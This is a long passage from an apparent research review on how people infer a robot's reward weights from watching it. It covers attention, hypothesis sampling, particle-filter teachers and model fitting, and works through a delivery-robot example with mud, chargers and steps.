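Forcing people to attend to a feature can also change what they learn. In *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, some participants had to report a distracting item's color, which predicted reward, while others had to report its location, which didn't. Only those who reported the color showed a significant learned tendency for reward-predicting colors to capture their attention. The groups did not differ in how aware they were that color predicted reward. This suggests that asking people after each clip how hard the car braked could help teach them about the robot.

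Ignoring a feature completely is an extreme case. The model in *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* multiplies the learned value of each feature by an attention weight, so people can partly notice a feature. On the charger road, suppose an exact observer knows that a charger is worth 3.5 but gives it only a fraction a of its full weight. The detour then implies m ≥ 4 − 3.5a, and m = 3 remains possible as long as a is at least 2/7, so even fairly poor attention would be enough to avoid the worst mistake here.

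People may also learn about features that they should ignore. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* models them as updating the values of a relevant and an irrelevant feature at the same rate after every reward, even though they were told which one matters. If this is right, giving viewers the correct list of features may not keep them from learning about others.

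In all of these experiments, people (or rats, in related work) learn from rewards they receive themselves. If they attend to the wrong feature, they soon earn less, which gives them a reason to try another. Someone watching a robot gets no such signal unless its behavior surprises them, so they may attend to the wrong features for longer. The experiments also don't show which features viewers of a particular robot will miss.

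### Introducing features a few at a time

If people can attend to only a few features, it seems natural to start with easy examples and add complications gradually. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested a version of this in its second study, ordering examples by how much they narrowed down the weights. A third of participants saw the examples from least to most informative, a third saw them in reverse order, and a third saw only highly informative ones.

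Overall, the three groups did equally well. The group that saw only highly informative examples got 46 percent of the hardest tests right, compared with 34 percent for the group that went from easy to hard (p = 0.05). On the easier tests it did slightly worse than the others, but not significantly. Reversing the order made almost no difference. People seem to have done best on tests that resembled their examples, which the researchers took as a hint that some were imitating instead of inferring weights.

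This study varied difficulty, but one example could still reveal several weights at once. The researchers suspected that this was hard to take in and proposed teaching one weight at a time. They also suggested replacing a complicated objective with a simpler one that leads to nearly the same behavior, since people can reason about only about four variables at once. Huang's results are a reason for caution about such simplification, because dropping even a lightly weighted feature changed the car's strategy in many of the examples.

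Lee and colleagues tested the first proposal a year later. Their teacher "masks" a feature by leaving out every example that would reveal anything about its weight. Each example has to involve at least two features, because behavior reveals only the ratios between weights. In the delivery task, the teacher could start with mud and steps, then use chargers and steps, then all three.

On the muddy road, the first stage would be the original pair of examples, which show that m is between 2 and 4. In the second stage, the robot would walk 2 extra steps to a charger on one empty road and refuse to walk 4 extra steps on another, which shows that c is also between 2 and 4. An exact observer would then learn nothing new from the confusing road with both mud and a charger, because it shows that m + c ≥ 4, which already follows from the two lower limits.

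Introducing features this way had no significant effect on overall test scores (p = 0.18), mental effort or how informative people found the examples. As described above, it appeared to help only people taught with the belief model, and only on easy tests. The researchers suggest that three features may be too few for masking to help much. A robot with more features, such as a car with five or a household robot with twenty, would be a better test.

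In both studies, the researchers told participants in advance which features counted. This was sensible, but it means the studies tested whether people can handle several known features, not what happens when they are unaware of one.

Recent work on teaching algorithms often still assumes that the teacher and learner use the same features. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, cite Haug and colleagues on mismatched features but make this assumption themselves. Their paper is still useful here for its main result, that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. Their teacher therefore first picks a set of environments that constrain the reward weights in different ways, then picks the feedback to give in each.

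The delivery robot would have this problem in a neighborhood where every way around a patch of mud passes a charger. With one patch on the direct route, the robot takes the detour whenever it adds fewer than m + c steps, so a viewer can infer from its choices that m + c is about 6.5, but not the separate values of m and c. To learn those, even a viewer who notices both features would have to see the robot on a street with only one of them.

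## Observers who hold only a few hypotheses at a time

In the models so far, an observer who overlooks some features can still keep a probability for every candidate value of the rest. This is easy when m has only three values, but the five features of a self-driving car allow infinitely many candidates. Even Huang's teacher used a random sample of 1,000, and nobody watching a car keeps that many probabilities in mind. Some psychologists think people instead sample one or a few candidates to consider, and that more probable candidates are more likely to come to mind.

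### A group can look Bayesian when nobody in it does

After the two muddy roads, the normalized soft observer with β = 1 gives m = 3 a probability of 0.51 and the other two values 0.24 each. Suppose 100 people have seen both roads. If each person works out these probabilities and names the most probable value, all 100 say 3, the correct value. If each person instead draws one value at random according to the probabilities, about 51 say 3, and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5. A researcher who looked only at these last totals would see almost exactly the Bayesian posterior, even though each person holds a single value and about half of them hold a wrong one.

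*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes real data with this pattern. In one task, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven test objects. The proportion of people who put an object in a given category matched a Bayesian model almost perfectly, but the model predicted each person's set of seven answers poorly, even when it allowed for random slips. Each person seemed to have settled on one or a few sorting rules and applied them throughout. In another task, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best Bayesian answer, but the guesses were as spread out as the posterior itself. If everyone had computed the whole posterior and reported its middle, the guesses would have been close together.

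Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that such predictions look optimal only because they are averaged over many people. People who each remember a few cakes would produce the same spread of predictions without doing any Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues concede that the two explanations are hard to tell apart, but they cite evidence for sampling. Two guesses by the same person are less alike when more time separates them. They are also less alike in people with less working memory, who may be worse at remembering their first guess. Both results would be harder to explain if people relied on a fixed set of remembered cakes.

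The evidence for sampling comes mainly from people's choices. When people give graded judgments, such as how likely one thing is to cause another, they seem to use much more of the posterior. Participants in the driving experiment picked one path and also rated all four, so sampling may have affected their picks more than their ratings.

### Why one sample can be enough

Sampling so little looks careless, but Vul and colleagues argue that it can be the best policy for someone whose time is limited. Suppose there are two options, and the posterior gives the better one a probability p of being correct. A person who draws an odd number of samples, k, and goes with the majority picks the better option with probability

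q = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of k. This person is correct with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), because the better option is itself correct only with probability p. If all values of p are equally common, random guessing is right 50 percent of the time, one sample 67 percent, three samples 70 percent, and the full posterior 75 percent. The first sample therefore brings two-thirds of the possible improvement.

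Further samples also take time. Suppose a person has 100 seconds, needs one second to act on each decision, and earns $1 for each correct one. Random guessing earns about $50. If drawing a sample also takes a second, a person who draws one per decision makes only 50 decisions and can earn at most $50. Sampling earns more than guessing when it is quick compared with acting. If each error loses as much as a correct answer earns, one sample per decision remains best until acting takes about ten times as long as sampling. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks, though they call this speculation. They also found that in 25 published experiments on repeated choices, people behaved as if they drew more samples when more money was at stake (r = 0.61).

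The argument is weaker for someone learning about a robot, because Vul and colleagues assume that the correct answer is as uncertain as the posterior suggests, whereas the delivery robot's mud penalty is 3 whatever anyone believes. On the road with three patches and a 14-step way round, the robot crosses the mud. A robot with m = 1 or m = 3 would cross, so after the two muddy roads the posterior gives crossing a probability of 0.76. The table shows how often a person would predict correctly.

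| Samples drawn | The robot always crosses | The robot crosses with probability 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 63% |
| 3 | 85% | 68% |
| 5 | 90% | 71% |
| Full posterior | 100% | 76% |

Relying on one sample lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points when the answer is fixed, but by only about half as much when the answer is uncertain, because the less probable option is then sometimes right. Someone viewing well-chosen examples can therefore gain more by thinking longer than someone guessing about cakes can.

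An observer who draws only a few samples can also overlook an unlikely disaster. If a passenger's posterior gives a 10 percent chance that the car will pull out in front of a truck, a passenger who draws three samples will miss that outcome 73 percent of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may compensate by thinking of extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

### Keeping a hypothesis until an example counts against it

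Drawing a new sample after every example would mean going back to the posterior each time. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, propose a cheaper procedure:

1. Draw one hypothesis from the prior.
2. When an example arrives, work out how probable it is under that hypothesis.
3. Keep the hypothesis with exactly that probability.
4. Otherwise, draw a hypothesis from the posterior given all the examples so far. This can turn out to be the same one again.
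5. Repeat from step 2 for the next example.

On the muddy road, a third of people start with each value of m. The robot then takes the short detour, and each person keeps their value with a probability equal to the detour's probability under that value, which is 0.27 for m = 1, 0.73 for m = 3 and 0.95 for m = 5. The rest, about 35 percent of the whole group, draw again. After that, 37 percent of the group hold m = 3 (24 percent who kept it and 13 percent who have just drawn it), which matches the posterior.

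This match follows from the procedure. The proportion of people who start with θ and keep it is P(θ)P(ξ | θ). By Bayes' rule, that equals s · P(θ | ξ), where s is the proportion of the whole group who keep their hypothesis. The remaining 1 − s draw θ with probability P(θ | ξ), which adds (1 − s) · P(θ | ξ) and brings the total to P(θ | ξ). The group therefore follows Bayes' rule after every example, although each person changes their mind only occasionally. People who draw again still need some way to sample from the posterior, so the procedure doesn't remove all the difficult computation.

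Bonawitz and colleagues tested this on children of about four and five and on undergraduates. In their first experiment, 36 children and 60 adults guessed which red and yellow blocks would light up when they touched, saw one demonstration, and guessed again. Among people whose first guess already fitted the demonstration, 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults changed it. If everyone had drawn a fresh hypothesis, about 42 percent of those children and 62 percent of those adults would have changed their guess. The strict version of win-stay, lose-sample predicts that none of them would, so these five people did not follow it.

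In the next two experiments, red blocks switched a machine on five times in six, green blocks three times in six, and blue blocks once in six. People guessed the color of a block that had lost its cover, before and after each of four trials. Under the procedure, someone who guessed red and then saw the machine stay off would keep that guess with probability 1/6. The table gives the log-likelihood of people's guesses under the procedure and under independent sampling, in which people draw a new guess every time. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

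| | Win-stay, lose-sample | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 adults | −215 | −251 |
| 40 children, same questioner throughout | −217 | −197 |
| 40 children, new questioner each time | −172 | −200 |

The children in the middle row changed their guesses more than the procedure predicts. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that the children took a repeated question from the same adult as a hint that they were wrong. The researchers reran the experiment with a new adult for each trial, and the children were more consistent.

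In an additional study, 20 adults saw the machine switch on eight times and then stay off twice. More than 90 percent still said the block was red. A version of the procedure that uses only the last two trials predicts a sudden shift away from red, so people's new guesses seem to take the earlier evidence into account.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't start over after each example. They are weaker evidence that people sample, because independent sampling is a weak alternative to test against. Someone with an unusual prior who computed the whole posterior and always named the most probable color would also stick to their guess, as would someone who dislikes changing their mind.

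In the second experiment, adults reached a conclusion faster than the Bayesian model did. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that the adults, who saw a prepared slideshow, assumed someone was trying to teach them. People who know that a teacher has picked a robot's examples may likewise read more into them.

### A few particles and the order of examples

A particle filter keeps a few candidate hypotheses, called particles, which is more than a single hypothesis but less than a full posterior. Each particle has a share of the total probability. A new example changes the shares, and from time to time the filter draws a new set of particles in proportion to them. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) used particle filters to explain how people might approximate Bayesian inference when they learn categories.

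The number of particles matters because people's conclusions often depend on the order in which they see the evidence. Bayes' rule predicts no such effect for the observers in this report's example, since multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same result. Order also makes nearly no difference to a filter with thousands of particles, but a filter with only a few can lose a candidate before the evidence in its favor arrives.

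Suppose an observer has three particles, one on each value of m, and draws three new ones after each example. When the robot takes the short detour, the shares become 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49. The chance that none of the three new particles lands on m = 1 is 64 percent. If that happens, the crossing on the long-detour road comes too late to help m = 1. These are the average beliefs of many such observers after both examples:

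| Order of examples | m = 1 | m = 3 (true) | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour, then long | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Long detour, then short | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Exact posterior, either order | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The first example has too much influence, an effect psychologists call primacy. After the short detour, 24 percent of these observers also have no particle left on the true value, which the average does not show. No later example can bring that value back unless they think of new candidates. Starting with a high-stakes road, where the robot walks four extra steps to avoid two patches, would reduce the 24 percent to 17. So if people do think with a few particles, a teacher should begin with an example that clearly favors the true objective and leave one-sided examples for later.

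By contrast, a group that follows win-stay, lose-sample always matches the posterior, so reversing the examples would not change the group's final answers. In the 2021 study by Lee, Admoni and Simmons, reversing an easy-to-hard series made almost no difference. But the study is a poor test of primacy because its examples differed in how much they revealed, not in which wrong value they favored.

### A particle filter that tracks the learner

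Lee and colleagues (2024) use a particle filter to model a person's beliefs about a robot's reward weights. Each particle is one set of weights that the person might think is correct. Because only the ratios between weights matter, they scale every set to length 1. With three features (mud, recharging and steps), this places the particles on the surface of a sphere. The person starts out believing that each step lowers the reward, so the particles start on the part of the sphere where the weight on steps is negative.

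As with the exact observer, each example produces half-spaces. For each half-space, the filter multiplies the share of a particle at position x by a factor proportional to

f(x) = 1 if μ · x ≥ 0, and e^(κ μ · x) if μ · x < 0

Here μ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the side consistent with the robot's path, and κ sets how sharply the factor falls on the other side. If only steps and mud count and the robot takes the short detour, which implies m ≥ 2, a filter with κ = 10 multiplies a particle's share by 0.04 at m = 1 and by 0.81 at m = 1.9, and treats all values above 2 alike. Repeating the detour therefore can't favor m = 5 over m = 3, whereas it does for the normalized soft observer.

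Unlike the soft observer, the filter also ignores the size of the stakes when κ is fixed. Taking four extra steps to avoid two patches implies m ≥ 2, as does taking two extra steps to avoid one. The filter therefore responds the same way to both examples, whereas an observer who judges lost reward learns more from the first, where the difference in reward is larger. If people find large differences easier to judge, the filter will underestimate what they learn from high-stakes examples.

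A full update works like this:

1. Turn the example into half-spaces. A wrong test answer also gives one, from the comparison between the person's path and the correct path.
2. Multiply each particle's share by f for each half-space.
3. If the shares now add up to less than a set threshold, the new information contradicts almost everything the filter held, so reset it.
4. Otherwise, rescale the shares to add up to 1 and compute the effective sample size, 1 / Σ wᵢ², where wᵢ is the share of particle i.
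5. If the effective sample size is too low, draw a new set of particles in proportion to their shares.

The effective sample size measures how many particles still carry meaningful weight. It equals the number of particles if all have equal weight, and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. For the soft observer's three candidates on the muddy road, it is 2.6 after one pair of examples and 1.1 after five, when two of the candidates have almost no weight. Drawing new particles shifts computation to the plausible part of the sphere. Huang and colleagues' teacher instead keeps the same candidates and changes only their probabilities.

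The teacher chooses the next example by comparing the robot's path with what the person might expect, as in the researchers' 2022 study. Here, though, it takes those expectations from the filter. It first draws a temporary set of particles, favoring those with large shares. It then picks a few of these, each time taking the one farthest from those already picked. Neighboring particles usually predict the same path, so a spread-out selection covers more of the mistakes a person might make.

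### What reduced regret by 43 percent?

Lee and colleagues tested their teacher with 206 people, of whom they kept 204, or 68 per group. Everyone learned two grid games: the delivery task and a harder one in which the agent could fetch a skateboard to make each move cheaper. The groups differed in how the lessons responded to them:

- The open group only watched examples, which the teacher chose in advance with the 2022 method.
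- The partial group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they got it wrong.
- The full group received, after a wrong answer, an extra example aimed at the mistake, then further tests until they got one right.

In every group, the median total of examples and tests was 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard game. Everyone then predicted the agent's path in six new layouts per game. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the person's path would earn than the best path.

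Average regret was 0.42 in the open group, 0.29 in the partial group and 0.24 in the full group. The full group's regret was 43 percent lower than the open group's (p = 0.027). Most of this reduction came from the skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The full group did not rate their own understanding higher than the other groups rated theirs. In the skateboard game, the partial group found the lessons less usable than the open group did, and some of its members wanted more examples to clear up their confusion.

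The result is good evidence for the combination of tests, feedback, extra examples and the new belief model. It provides little evidence about the belief model alone, because the open group had none of these. The partial group showed about 70 percent of the improvement, although it did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Practice could explain much of the improvement, because the partial and full groups spent part of their lessons predicting paths, the same task as in the final test, while the open group only watched.

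Even the extra examples depend only partly on the filter. The teacher finds the mistake by comparing the person's answer with the correct one, then looks for a simple example that addresses it. A much cruder program could do that. To measure what the filter adds, researchers would need another group that received the same tests and feedback but got its extra examples from a teacher without the filter. This experiment would be worthwhile because the filter is the most complicated part of the system.

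### A computing tool or a claim about the mind

Lee and colleagues' particle filter does not depend on people having only a few hypotheses. Engineers use particles to approximate a posterior with little computation, and they treat the loss of good candidates as a defect to fix with more particles or better resampling. A psychologist who thinks people reason with a few particles would treat the same losses as predictions about human error. The success of a teacher that uses a particle filter is therefore not evidence that its students reason with a few particles.

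*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used the same filter and had 25 participants explain their test answers in their own words. Fifteen mostly mentioned features and trade-offs, while two mostly described copying earlier examples. This supports the idea that people infer weights. It doesn't show how many values of m they consider at once, because a person considering just one can talk about trade-offs as easily as a person considering a hundred.

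If people do follow win-stay, lose-sample, the teacher can keep P(θ*) as its target, because P(θ*) is then also the proportion of viewers who currently hold the true objective. However, the number of examples people need changes. Viewers who name the most probable value would all be right after one pair of muddy roads, but when viewers each hold one sampled value, it takes four pairs for 90 percent of them to hold m = 3.

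The same example also affects people differently depending on which hypothesis they hold. Seeing the robot cross the mud makes most people who hold m = 5 reconsider, but 95 percent of those who hold m = 1 would keep it without reconsidering. People who hold m = 1 need to see a detour instead, which is one reason to find out what a person believes before choosing the next example.

Neither of these two robot-teaching studies tests whether viewers hold one hypothesis, a few or a whole posterior. The block experiments suggest a way to test this. Viewers would see the short detour and then the long one, and after each example they would predict the robot's path on several new roads without being told the answers. With β = 1, the accounts make clearly different predictions. People who compute the whole posterior and name its most probable value would all say m = 5 after the detour and m = 3 after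 the crossing. Under win-stay, lose-sample, 45 percent of those who said 5 would say it again, compared with 24 percent under independent sampling. Showing another group the roads in the opposite order would test for primacy.

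## Fitting observer models to what people predict

Huang and colleagues set τ and β by reasoning about how people probably learn. Researchers can also estimate both values from people's answers, but an observer model describes only beliefs, so predicting an answer takes two more steps.

### From belief to answer

1. The observer's rule turns the examples into a belief over the weights. After both muddy roads, the normalized soft observer at β = 1 gives m = 1, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.24.
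2. The belief turns into a prediction about a new road, by averaging what a robot would do under each candidate. On the road with three patches and a 14-step way round, robots with m = 1 and m = 3 should cross. An observer who expects perfect behavior therefore gives crossing a probability of 0.76. One who expects the robot to be as erratic as the likelihood implies gives it only 0.62.
3. The person turns the prediction into an answer. Some people might always name the more probable route, while others might name each route as often as they believe in it.

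A single rule covers both ways of answering:

P(answer k) = p_k^η / Σ p_i^η

Here p_k is the predicted probability of route k, and η sets how decisively the person answers. If p is 0.62 for crossing, 62 percent of answers are "cross" at η = 1, 73 percent at η = 2, and nearly all when η is very large. This is the softmax rule that *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses for choices between options of different value, with log p as the value. Ratings need a separate rule, for example that they increase linearly with the predicted probability.

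### Estimating the sharpness

The usual way to fit β is to find the value that makes people's actual answers most probable. That means multiplying the probabilities of all the answers, but a long product of small numbers soon rounds to zero on a computer, so programs add up logarithms instead:

LL(β) = Σ log P(answer i | β)

Suppose 20 people watch the robot on both muddy roads and then predict what it will do on the three-patch road, and 16 correctly say that it will cross. Under the table's assumptions, they expect an erratic robot and answer with η = 1.

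| β | Predicted share who say "cross" | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | −12.5 |
| 1 | 62% | −11.5 |
| 2 | 79% | −10.0 |
| 5 | 99% | −17.5 |

The best-fitting value of β is just above 2. A model in which all 20 people learned nothing and answered by tossing a coin has a log-likelihood of −13.9, which is better than the model with β = 5. The β = 5 model fits badly because it makes wrong answers very unlikely, and four people answered wrongly. The exact observer assigns wrong answers zero probability, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity. To fit it, researchers have to assume that people give some share of their answers at random.

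The tolerance τ is harder to estimate. On both muddy roads, the robot would have wasted exactly one step's worth of reward under the wrong candidate. Every τ below 1 therefore leads to one belief, and every τ of 1 or more leads to another, so people's answers can show only whether τ is below 1. Roads that vary more in how much reward would be wasted would narrow the estimate.

Wilson and Collins recommend a test called parameter recovery before a researcher trusts a fitted value. The researcher simulates answers with a known β, fits the model to them, and checks whether the fit returns that value. In their example, a simulated player chooses between two slot machines 1,000 times, and recovery works best when the true β is between 1 and 10. Very large values are hard to recover because they all produce almost the same behavior. On the three-patch road, β = 5 already predicts 99 percent correct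 answers, so β = 50 would predict almost the same answers. Some parameters in a model can also be harder to recover than others. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, the exponents were generally the least reliable parameters. Each participant in the driving study gave only six choices and 24 ratings, so an estimate of β for one person would probably be very rough.

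A model with more parameters will almost always fit the answers better, even if it describes people worse. A model with one parameter per answer fits perfectly but can't predict new answers. The standard remedy is to fit the model on some of the data and score it on the rest. If people who saw the same series of examples appear in both parts, the test only measures how well the model predicts more answers to those examples. A teacher will use the model to choose new examples, so a better test is to hold out everyone who saw a particular series.

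### Answers that several models explain equally well

The soft observer with β just above 2 predicts that 80 percent of people will say "cross," which matches the 16 out of 20 who did. A threshold observer with τ below 1 is certain, after both muddy roads, that m = 3 and that the robot will cross. It also predicts 80 percent if people give 40 percent of their answers at random, because half of those will be "cross" by chance. A soft observer with β = 1 predicts 80 percent too if η is about 2.8. People may therefore be inferring fairly well, inferring perfectly but answering carelessly, or inferring poorly but answering decisively, and even asking 2,000 people the same question would not show which.

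Another road, with one patch and a 12-step way round, can show how often people answer carelessly, because the robot crosses the patch under every value of m. The soft observer with β = 2 predicts that nearly everyone will get this right, whereas people who give 40 percent of their answers at random would be right only 80 percent of the time.

Telling β apart from η is harder. Asking people again after more examples should help, because more examples change what people believe but not how they turn a belief into an answer. But after five pairs of muddy roads, the model with β = 2 and η = 1 predicts 88 percent correct and the one with β = 1 and η = 2.8 predicts 93 percent, a difference far too small to detect with twenty people.

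Sometimes the examples make two models impossible to tell apart. In the high-stakes pair, the direct route has two patches and the ways round take 8 and 12 steps. After seeing this pair, both the exact observer and the threshold observer with τ = 1.5 are certain that m = 3, so they answer every possible question in the same way. The original muddy roads are worse for teaching, but they do distinguish the two models, because the exact observer again becomes certain while the threshold observer learns nothing. On the three-patch road, the exact observer would then always predict crossing, while the threshold observer would give crossing a probability of 2/3.

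The choice of test matters in the same way when the alternative to reward inference is exemplar-based prediction, which copies what the robot did on the most similar road. Suppose someone predicts this way, judging similarity by the length of the detour, and has seen the robot go round when that added 2 steps and cross when going round would have added 4. (Detours on a grid add an even number of steps.) On every road with one patch, this person gives the same answers as someone who knows that m = 3. The two also agree on the three-patch road, because its long detour resembles the 4-step one.

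A person who relies on resemblance and one who knows the mud penalty disagree about a road with two mud patches and an 8-step detour. The detour adds 4 steps, so the first person expects the robot to cross the mud. The second calculates a total penalty of 10 for crossing and 8 for the detour, and expects the robot to go round.

### Simulating the models before comparing them

Researchers can find out in advance whether an experiment will separate their models. This check, called model recovery, works as follows:

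1. Simulate a full set of answers from one model.
2. Fit every model to those answers, as if they came from people.
3. Record which model fits best.
4. Repeat many times for each model, and tabulate how often the fit identifies the right one.

The result is a confusion matrix, with a row for each model that produced the answers and a column for each model that fit them best. Suppose each simulated viewer either knows that m = 3 or relies on resemblance, and slips on 10 percent of answers. If the test has only one-patch roads, the fit identifies a viewer's method no better than chance. With one road on which the models disagree, it identifies a single viewer's method 90 percent of the time, and with three such roads, 97 percent. If viewers slip on 30 percent of answers, these figures fall to 70 and 78 percent.

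Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) made this check with 43 people in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. Participants watched two other players choose between slot machines that paid out in food. The participants never saw the payouts, but they knew which foods each player liked. One player's tastes were similar to their own and the other's were dissimilar. Sometimes the participants chose a machine for themselves.

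Someone who only imitates can cope with the dissimilar player by reversing that player's choices, which swaps the best and worst machines but leaves the middle one in place. Participants, however, chose the middle machine less often after watching the dissimilar player than after watching the similar one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave their imitation model a parameter for reversing choices, but a model that inferred the payouts still fit almost every participant better. Confusion matrices showed that the two models could be distinguished by their fit. Most of the difference came from the middle machine, which served the same purpose as the two-patch road. One important difference from robot teaching is that participants knew what the players wanted and had to infer what the machines paid, whereas someone watching the delivery robot knows the road and has to infer what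 the robot wants.

Model recovery is often less successful. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) tested it on models of how people plan ahead. Simpler models often fit data simulated from the fullest model best, probably because the fullest model contained all of their update rules. Models that combine several ways of reasoning generally carry this risk.

Choosing test items on which the candidate models disagree can help to tell the models apart. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) uses such items to compare models of how people judge faces. In simulations for *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), they led to the right model more often than random items did.

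More data may not help identify the right model if the candidates are too flexible. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted each of 20 image-recognition networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then simulated answers from each network, with as much inconsistency as people show, and fitted all 20 to the simulated answers. Even with millions of answers, the network that had produced them predicted them best less than 80 percent of the time. Every network was scored on held-out pictures, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the errors. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the fitting itself, which changes how similar each network treats different pictures as being and makes the networks harder to tell apart. Observer models have far fewer adjustable parameters, but testing them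 on held-out data doesn't rule out this problem either.

### Combining reward inference with resemblance

In the driving study, people predicted poorly when they had seen only the opposite strategy. Huang considers three explanations. People may learn the car's behavior directly, they may infer an objective that changes with the situation, or they may first guess the strategy and then the most likely path within it. She develops only the first into a model, which takes the smaller of two scores for each path ξ in a new situation E:

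P(ξ | examples) ∝ min( Σ P(ξ | θ) P(θ | examples), Σ g_E(E, E_i) · g_T(ξ, ξ_i) )

The first score is the reward-inference prediction, summed over the candidate weights. The second is an exemplar-based prediction, summed over the examples. The factor g_E is 1 if the new situation and example i belong to the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. The factor g_T compares the paths and is 0 if they follow different strategies. Taking the smaller score models a cautious person, who expects a path only if both lines of reasoning support it.

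For paths that follow the same strategy, Huang sets g_T equal to the physical distance between them. Taken literally, this would make paths that are less like the examples more likely. She says she intends the opposite, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up.

In the delivery robot example, let g_T be 1 for paths with the same strategy, and suppose someone has seen only the short detour. Reward inference at β = 1 gives crossing a probability of 0.54 on the long-detour road. This person has never seen the robot cross, so the exemplar score for crossing is 0. The hybrid therefore rules out crossing and predicts that the robot will go round. Once the person has seen both muddy roads, both exemplar scores are 1, and the hybrid makes the same predictions as reward inference alone. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two models only by testing people who have not seen one of the strategies.

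Huang compared the models with the confidence ratings from the driving studies, averaged over everyone who had seen the same examples:

| Model | Correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|
| Reward inference alone (five models) | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Exemplar-based prediction alone | 0.40 |
| Hybrid | 0.40 to 0.61 |

At its best, the hybrid accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 16 percent for the best reward-inference model. Huang concludes that people use both kinds of reasoning. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but at the low end of its range the hybrid does no better than the exemplar model alone.

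The comparison also somewhat favors the hybrid. Huang proposed it because of the coverage pattern in these same studies, then tested it on them without holding out any data. The rule that gives unseen strategies a score of 0 largely restates that pattern. The classes and strategies come from rules she wrote by hand, so the model has more freedom than its parameter count suggests. A much better test would use new viewers and a different car.

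Averaging the ratings can also hide differences between viewers. If half the viewers inferred weights and the other half relied on resemblance, the average rating would reflect both methods even though no individual combined them. The mean of the two scores should then predict the average ratings better than the smaller score does. After the short detour alone, for example, crossing gets 0.27 under the mean and 0 under the minimum. Huang doesn't report a comparison with the mean. Fitting each model to individual viewers would test more directly whether they combine the methods, if each viewer answered enough questions.

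A correlation of 0.61 is also hard to judge without knowing how consistent people are. In Avitan and Golan's data, one person's answer matched the majority of the others only 67.8 percent of the time, so they did not expect a model to do better. For the driving ratings, Huang could split each group at random and correlate the averages of the two halves. If the halves correlated at only 0.3, even a perfect model's expected correlation with the full averages would be only about 0.68, and the best hybrid would already be close to that limit.

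### How people explain their predictions

After their experiment with 147 people, Lage and colleagues asked participants how they had reasoned, and the answers depended heavily on the setting. In the simulated HIV treatment, 78 percent said they chose by resemblance to the cases they had seen, and only one person mentioned reasoning about what the treatment was for. People who saw examples chosen for an imitator got 45 percent of their predictions right, compared with 33 percent for those who saw examples chosen for reward inference and 25 percent expected from guessing.

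On the grid, 27 percent of people described something like reward inference, 15 percent described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same whichever examples people saw, at 38 percent in one group and 37 percent in the other. But the 20 people who described reward inference got 66 percent right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27 percent.

Studies that fit models to choices also disagree about which method people use. Collette and colleagues found that people use reward inference. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* reports three experiments in which seeing a demonstrator choose an option made people value it more, without requiring them to model the demonstrator. Both studies verified on simulated data that their fits could recover the right model, so the disagreement probably reflects differences between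 the tasks.

Narayan, in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, collected explanations during the lessons instead of afterwards. Her 25 participants gave 363 explanations of their test answers, and two coders sorted these into five types. On the 72 explanations that both coded, they agreed 78 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63, a moderate level. Narayan then classified each participant by the type of explanation they gave most often:

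| Learning style | What the explanations mention | People |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | features, costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| Procedural | the task's goal or instructions | 4 |
| Understanding | confidence or confusion | 3 |
| Imitation | earlier examples and tests | 2 |
| Other | none of these | 1 |

The people who reasoned about trade-offs generally found more optimal paths than the rest, and their mistakes lost less reward, both straight after the lessons and a day or so later. The one person in the "other" group sometimes did better than they did.

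Narayan takes the size of the first group as support for modeling viewers with IRL. But the procedural and understanding styles are weak evidence of how people infer. For example, a person who writes that the robot should save energy may have compared the routes carefully without describing how.

The difference in performance is harder to interpret. Narayan doesn't report a significance test for it, and an average over two imitators means very little. Some participants wrote brief or nonsensical explanations, and anyone that inattentive would probably do badly on the tests whatever their method. The lessons came from a teacher that assumed reward inference, so they may have favored participants who used it. Narayan also raises the possibility that people who naturally reason about trade-offs are better at these tasks.

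### The best predictor may not be the best teacher

A model can predict people's answers well and still choose poor examples for them. In the driving data, the five reward-inference models predicted the ratings about equally well, so fit alone would have given little reason to prefer the model with the threshold rule and physical distance, whose examples led to the highest scores. The hybrid predicted the ratings best, but Huang never used it to choose examples for people.

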